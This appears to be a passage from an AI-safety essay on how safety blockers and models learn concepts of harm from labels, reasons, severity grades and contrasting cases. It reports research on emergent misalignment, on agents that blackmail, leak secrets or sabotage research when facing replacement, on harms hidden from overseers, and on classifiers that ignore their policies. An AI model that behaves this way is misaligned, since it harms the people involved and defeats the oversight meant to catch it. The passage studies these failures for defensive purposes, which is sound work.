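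Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour affects a model's behaviour more broadly. Nadaf found that a 14-billion-parameter model had internal directions distinguishing a reckless speaker from a cautious one before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. This supports the idea that training strengthens a character the model already has. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented more than the broader misalignment. Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the original contrast between the insecure and educational framings. After fine-tuning on code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with the insecure framing and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational one.

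*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, it measures how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The farther away the question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If this explanation is right, a label has less influence on cases farther from the labelled example, and labels would help least with harms that look unlike the labelled ones.

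The effect is also less dependable than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment, but most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the repair with 120 examples.

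### Representing human judgement and being governed by it

Even if labels identify the right concept, people disagree about how much that achieves. Barnett, who had argued with Turner about the crash and the cover-up, took a hopeful view of language models in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). The post was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked and where researchers had long warned that it would be hard to specify a function that measures how good or bad any outcome is by human standards.

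Barnett argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function. When people describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome is good, it answers nearly as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought it mattered that people can see these answers, because a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or keep silent. The post did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

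Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a very capable system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the system prefers, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because the preferences have to include more. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but don't address the main problem. Barnett answered that the post had already distinguished between predicting what people approve of and shaping what the system prefers.

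The commenters then discussed whether a readable judge makes the main problem easier. One pointed out that a short instruction to ask GPT what is good now picks out roughly human values. Another replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others objected that a person on the telephone knows too little about the decision and is too slow to consult every time, whereas engineers can build a language model into the system. This is a good objection in the case of a blocker, which has to judge every action.

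Another comment, which applies directly to the count of 20 bits, is that as a model learns more about the world, every concept becomes easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose a weak model needs 40 bits to specify the intended concept and 30 for a rival, while a strong model needs 25 and 15. If each bit saved makes a concept twice as likely, the rival still starts out about a thousand times (2¹⁰) more likely than the intended concept in both models. Labels on which the two concepts agree can't reduce that advantage.

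In the blocking procedure, catastrophe labels are meant to train a blocker that represents the overseer's judgement and reports it. The blocker needs no preferences of its own, because the engineers have connected its verdicts to the agent's controls. If Barnett is right that language models can judge outcomes about as well as people, they already have most of what an ordinary blocker needs. The labels are not meant to give the agent the overseer's preferences, and the agent can learn to avoid being blocked without sharing the overseer's reasons.

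Training has to achieve more with the same labels when developers use them to teach a single language model to refuse harmful requests. No separate blocker enforces the verdict, so the model has to both recognize the harm and act on that recognition. Yudkowsky's distinction then applies in full. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that a model's ability to recognize harm is at least partly separate from its ability to produce it.

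A judge can also have a concept and fail to apply it, as GPT-3 did when Pope asked it directly about the man with the exploding eyes. Pope reported in the comments on Ziegler's post that telling the model to move through the text step by step helped, but that the exact wording mattered. When Pope told it to "think step by step" instead, it often went off topic. In one example, it listed some general questions about violence and concluded that the text contained none.

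Pope suggested asking the model several times whether the passage contained violence and blocking it if enough of the answers were yes. The models Aziz and colleagues studied had a similar problem on a much larger scale, since they represented the harm in a request but answered the request anyway. Finding the right concept inside a model therefore doesn't show that its verdicts depend on that concept.

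### Harms that nobody has described

A learner can't use labels to select a concept it doesn't have. If the overseer's concept has a prior probability of zero, no number of labels can raise that probability, and the learner will settle on whichever available concept fits best. This could be a problem for harms that are missing from human writing.

Sometimes a learner has the right concept of harm and lacks only a fact. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as safer refrigerants, because the gases they replaced were poisonous or flammable. Scientists first suggested in 1974 that the new gases could damage the ozone layer. A model trained on everything written by 1930 could have had an excellent concept of harm and still approved them, as a careful overseer would have. The same concept would have covered the damage once someone discovered it.

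The effect of labels is harder to predict for an outcome that people have not yet made up their minds about. Human writing would contain no settled judgment for the labels to pick out, so the overseer's first labels would have to provide one. The learner might generalize from those labels as the overseer would, or it might fit them to an older concept that happens to match. Experiments on familiar harms give little indication of which is more likely.

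Some rival concepts agree with the intended one on every familiar case. The most troublesome may be "the overseer would call this harmful", which differs from "this is harmful" when the overseer can't see the harm, for example because a car has deleted the record of a crash. A language model probably has a good version of the overseer concept, since it was originally trained to predict what people write. The commenter who compared how hard different concepts are to specify also thought prediction was probably much easier to specify than human values.

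An overseer's predictable mistakes favour the rival concept, "the overseer would call this harmful". Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong in ways that a good model of people could predict, such as by overlooking harms that are out of sight. The rival concept fits all 1,000 labels, but "this is harmful" fits them only if the 10 mistakes are treated as random errors. With an error rate of 1%, the log probability of the labels is then about 81 bits lower, which is four times the 20 bits needed to pick one concept out of a million. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because they would be equally unpredictable under both concepts.

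If the overseer made no mistakes, the labels would fit both concepts equally well, and the learner would choose between them based on its prior. To distinguish the two, someone has to find out what really happened in cases that would have fooled the overseer and label those cases accordingly.

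## What explanations, severity grades and contrasting cases add to a label

Saunders and colleagues suggested that overseers also explain what exactly caused each catastrophe, as one way to make their blocking procedure practical for complex tasks. This would take extra time, but it might let a blocker learn reliably from fewer examples. Half a minute of explanation for each of the 120 catastrophes in their Pong record would have added an hour to the four hours the overseer spent.

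Suppose a household robot picks up a carving knife and carries it across the kitchen towards a small child on the floor. The overseer stops it because the child could get badly hurt. At least four rules fit that one label:

- the *knife rule*: never hold a knife;
- the *child rule*: never go near a child;
- the *distance rule*: never bring a knife near a person;
- the *injury rule*: never do anything likely to injure somebody badly.

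The overseer has the injury rule in mind. Each row of the table adds one piece of information to the original label and lists the rules that still fit.

| What the overseer adds | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Knife, child, distance, injury |
| A mark on the knife in the camera image | Knife, distance, injury |
| The sentence "the knife could cut the child" | Distance, injury |
| A severity grade of 9 out of 10 | Knife, child, distance, injury |
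| The same scene with the child out of the house, labelled acceptable | Child, distance, injury |
| The same scene with a wooden spoon, labelled acceptable | Knife, distance, injury |
| The same scene with a pan of boiling oil, labelled catastrophic | Child, injury |
| "Not sure" about handing the knife, handle first, to a ten-year-old who is cooking | Injury |
| An invented scene in which the robot pours boiling water over an adult's hand, labelled catastrophic | Injury |

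### Reasons and grades

Marking the knife rules out the child rule, because under that rule the knife would make no difference. The sentence also connects the knife to the child, but it leaves open whether burns count as well as cuts. A language model would probably guess that they do. A small network trained from scratch on camera images couldn't use the sentence unless somebody first converted it into a form the network can process, such as a mark on the image.

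An overseer's stated reason may also not be the real one. An overseer who stopped the robot because it moved suddenly might still write that the child could get cut, because that seems like the sensible answer. Further labels can expose this. If the same overseer also stops the robot when it carries the knife slowly through an empty house, the child can't have been the whole reason.

A single severity grade shows how bad the outcome would be, which a stop hardly reveals, but it doesn't help identify the rule. Grades on several cases can also count against a rule. If the overseer gives the carving knife a 9 and a butter knife a 2, the knife, child and distance rules can't explain the difference.

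Grades also let engineers choose the cutoff after overseers have graded the cases. But one person's 4 may be another person's 2, as with the raters in *DisaBench*. Engineers can correct for this if every overseer grades some of the same cases.

### Pairs of cases and doubtful cases

When two scenes differ in one respect and get different labels, that difference must matter, at least in that setting. If the labels are the same, the learner finds out less, because a feature that makes no difference in one scene may change the label in another. For example, a sleeping dog in a kitchen doesn't change the label for a scene with a carving knife, but it might for a scene with a dropped pan.

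Someone has to think of the difference between two contrasting cases before building the pair. The spoon and the boiling oil are obvious choices once the four rules are written down, but an overseer who never thought of the child rule would have no reason to try a spoon.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a language model build such pairs for its own training. Each pair described two nearly identical dilemmas that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether the AI agent had proper authorization. The model also wrote the marking criteria and graded its own answers against both these criteria and a written description of good behaviour. The researchers started with 935 scenarios and ended with 7,137 pairs.

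The training used only single chat exchanges, but in the tests the model used tools over many steps. Its score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. In a test where an email agent about to be replaced can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let somebody die, the rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. This is good evidence that the whole method works on cases unlike the training set. However, the researchers didn't compare pairs with the same number of unpaired cases, so the pairing may account for a lot of the improvement or very little.

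A "not sure" answer in the table is evidence against the knife, child and distance rules. All three forbid handing a knife to a ten-year-old, so an overseer who followed one of them would have no doubts. Under the injury rule, the verdict depends on how likely an accident is, which people can reasonably be unsure about. But "not sure" can mean that the overseer doesn't know what the robot will do, or knows but can't decide whether it is acceptable. Only a second question would separate the two.

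Asking several overseers to label each case shows where people disagree, but it takes several times as much labelling. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) uses records of AI agents that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differed in only about a tenth of the records. If real labelling tasks are similar, one overseer could label most cases, with others added only for the doubtful ones. Knowing which cases are doubtful also helps engineers interpret a classifier's mistakes, because ambiguity can't explain why its verdict on a clear case changes.

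### Cases that have not happened

The robot might work in the kitchen for years without coming near anyone's hand with boiling water. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a way to ask about such cases in advance, which they called ReQueST. It works in a loop:

1. The system learns a model of how its surroundings behave, so that it can generate imaginary sequences of events.
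2. It searches for a sequence *τ* that maximizes *J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*), where *J* measures how useful a label would be, *p* is how likely the sequence is under the learned model, and *λ* sets how much realism counts.
3. The user labels each step of that sequence good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The system retrains several copies of a classifier on all the labels and searches again.

The researchers used four versions of *J*. The first looks for sequences on which the copies disagree. The second looks for the highest predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the system wrongly rates as good. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger. The fourth looks for sequences unlike any the user has labelled.

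If the four kitchen rules were four copies of the classifier, a search for disagreement would choose the boiling oil case before the boiling water case. The child and injury rules forbid carrying the oil towards the child and the other two allow it, so if all four are equally likely, the answer provides one bit of information. Only the injury rule forbids pouring the water over the adult's hand, so that answer provides 0.81 bits on average. The oil case leaves two possible rules, and one more well-chosen case always identifies the right one.

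Reddy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a runaway train. A rule that minimizes the number of people hurt and a rule against diverting the train into anyone agree if one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. Their method would generate a question about the rare case where the rules disagree because the current track has more people but the other has some too.

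In a simple navigation task, the method learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods didn't learn to recognize any, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The user was a program that always gave the right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether people judge imaginary scenes reliably.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the work with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors watched short imaginary clips and gave graded feedback by drawing a curve of how good or bad each moment was, rather than choosing among three labels. The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average, and the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most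 of the remaining falls happened while contractors explored the arena to provide data for a model of it.

People spent 160 hours on that exploration and ten drawing the curves, so about 94% of the human work went into making it possible to imagine the cases, and little went into judging them. A robot that has never seen boiling water in a kitchen can't ask about it. Lowering *λ* allows stranger cases, but Reddy and colleagues warn that with no weight on realism, people may not be able to understand what they are looking at.

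### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, contains the most direct comparison of verdicts with and without reasons. The researchers wanted to stop the company's models from misbehaving in invented scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

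The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell to 15%. This is close to training on labels, since they selected the examples only for the action taken. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that led the assistant to discuss its values and obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it usually gave ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. Cutting every dataset to the same 8,000 examples gave similar results.

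These scenarios resembled the test, so a model could have learned something narrow about them. The researchers also trained on conversations where a person faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This took about a twenty-eighth as much data, yet worked as well on the scenarios and better on a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step where a model rewrote its answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

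The reasons may not account for all of the benefit, because the instruction probably made the responses more careful in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues varied the written description of good behaviour that their model used during training. A version with only the titles of the principles worked less well than one that explained the values behind them. But a version that replaced those explanations with extra detailed rules did about as well, so the benefit in their experiment could have come from either kind of detail. They also found that a description covering only safety lowered the model's score on harmless tasks from 76.6 to 66.8.

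### When the reason and the examples disagree

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether written reasons can determine which rule a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one group of models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work fairly, and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both groups on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the cheapest price always led to the same choice.

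The next test used cases where following the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew. The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. The examples fit both motives, so the written motive determined which choice the model made.

When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

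The switch seems less strange because every example that distinguished the two motives favoured profit. An overseer's lapses can have the same effect. If an owner writes down the injury rule and then twice lets the robot carry boiling oil past the child, those two approvals may be the only labels about boiling oil.

Written rules also carried over only partly to situations without examples. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the final training demonstrated five of them. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never read the charter. The figures for a smaller model were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This matters for catastrophes because people often want to rule out things they can't safely demonstrate.

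In another version, the researchers rewarded a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then assigned the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, a model that can recite a reason doesn't necessarily act on it. The researchers tested this in an artificial world and ran most conditions only once, and they expect the leading companies to have better methods.

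A different approach is to teach the model to apply whatever principles it receives later. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles supplied at the time of use. On principles left out of training, the five trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that simply had the principles in their instructions. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. However, the comparisons only show which answer was better, and both answers could still break the principle.

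### Classifiers that read the rule

A blocker can also read a written rule each time it judges an action. Engineers could then change "keep knives away from children" to "keep anything sharp or hot away from children" without collecting new labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends such a model when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier or when the subject is too nuanced for a small one.

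Giving a model a written rule doesn't yet make labels unnecessary. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger of the two models. In a test that counted an answer as right only if it was correct under every policy at once, the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning may not reflect the policy it was asked to apply.

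In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether such classifiers use the rules. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list and asked again, so that the right answer was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically to read policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers shuffled the list.

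So DynaGuard often kept its verdict after the reason for it was gone. It may have relied on what generally looks harmful, which could help when the rules omit a hazard, such as boiling oil in a kitchen. But rewriting the rule would often fail to change what the blocker does. Training can target this problem directly. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose training data include contrasting pairs in which the content is the same but the policy and the label differ.

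A policy's wording can also affect a model's verdicts. Weng and colleagues asked four small language models to judge records of AI agents against a policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly always towards "safe", so the models were clearly using the policy. But rewriting the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated the same request. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to a section at the front. A much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such effect.

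A rule can give the wrong answer even when the robot understands its wording perfectly. Suppose the owner writes "keep sharp objects a metre away from children unless an adult asks for them". This forbids handing a schoolchild a pencil sharpener, if its hidden blade counts as sharp, but allows carrying boiling oil close to a child. It also lets the robot swing a knife past a baby if a distracted parent has just asked for the knife. Each correction lengthens the rule and adds borderline cases, and deciding them requires more labels or some understanding of the rule's purpose.

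Rules from one area may not help much in another either. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to a small classifier's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test with policies from the same area. The gains on two other tests were minor.

### Does alignment need language?

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that explanations in words are more than a convenience. On this view, robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication, whether between people or between people and machines. What sets language apart is that a speaker can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of new sentences whose meaning depends on their parts. A stop button offers nothing like that. LaCroix's main argument runs roughly as follows:

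1. When one party acts on behalf of another, as a mechanic does for a car owner, the problems arise mainly because one of them knows things that the other doesn't.
2. Value alignment is a problem with the same structure.
3. Solving such a problem takes some means of passing on information, and the more complex the information is, the more powerful the means must be.
4. Language is a uniquely powerful means of passing on information.
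5. Language is therefore necessary for sufficiently complex value alignment.

The conclusion follows only if the fourth step means that nothing weaker than language would be powerful enough. If it means that language is the best means available, weaker means might still be enough. In the kitchen example, two well-chosen labels can single out the injury rule from the four rules without any words from the overseer. LaCroix limits the claim to "sufficiently complex" alignment, which excludes an example this small, but the argument doesn't establish how complex values have to be before labels fail.

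The examples behind the first step also mostly concern a different gap in knowledge. The car owner doesn't know what the mechanic knows or does, whereas a catastrophe label is supposed to tell the agent what the person wants. Explaining the injury rule to the robot doesn't show the owner what the robot does when unobserved.

Language may not be strictly necessary, but it can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. This weaker version of the claim is more convincing. The two labels were enough only because somebody had already listed four rules, and a learner usually gets such a list from language. Without language, a learner might need separate labels for knives, hot oil, boiling water and every other way of getting hurt.

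Even if a shared language is necessary, that does not make it sufficient. In LaCroix's example, a mechanic who speaks the same language as the car owner can use it to recommend repairs that the car doesn't need.
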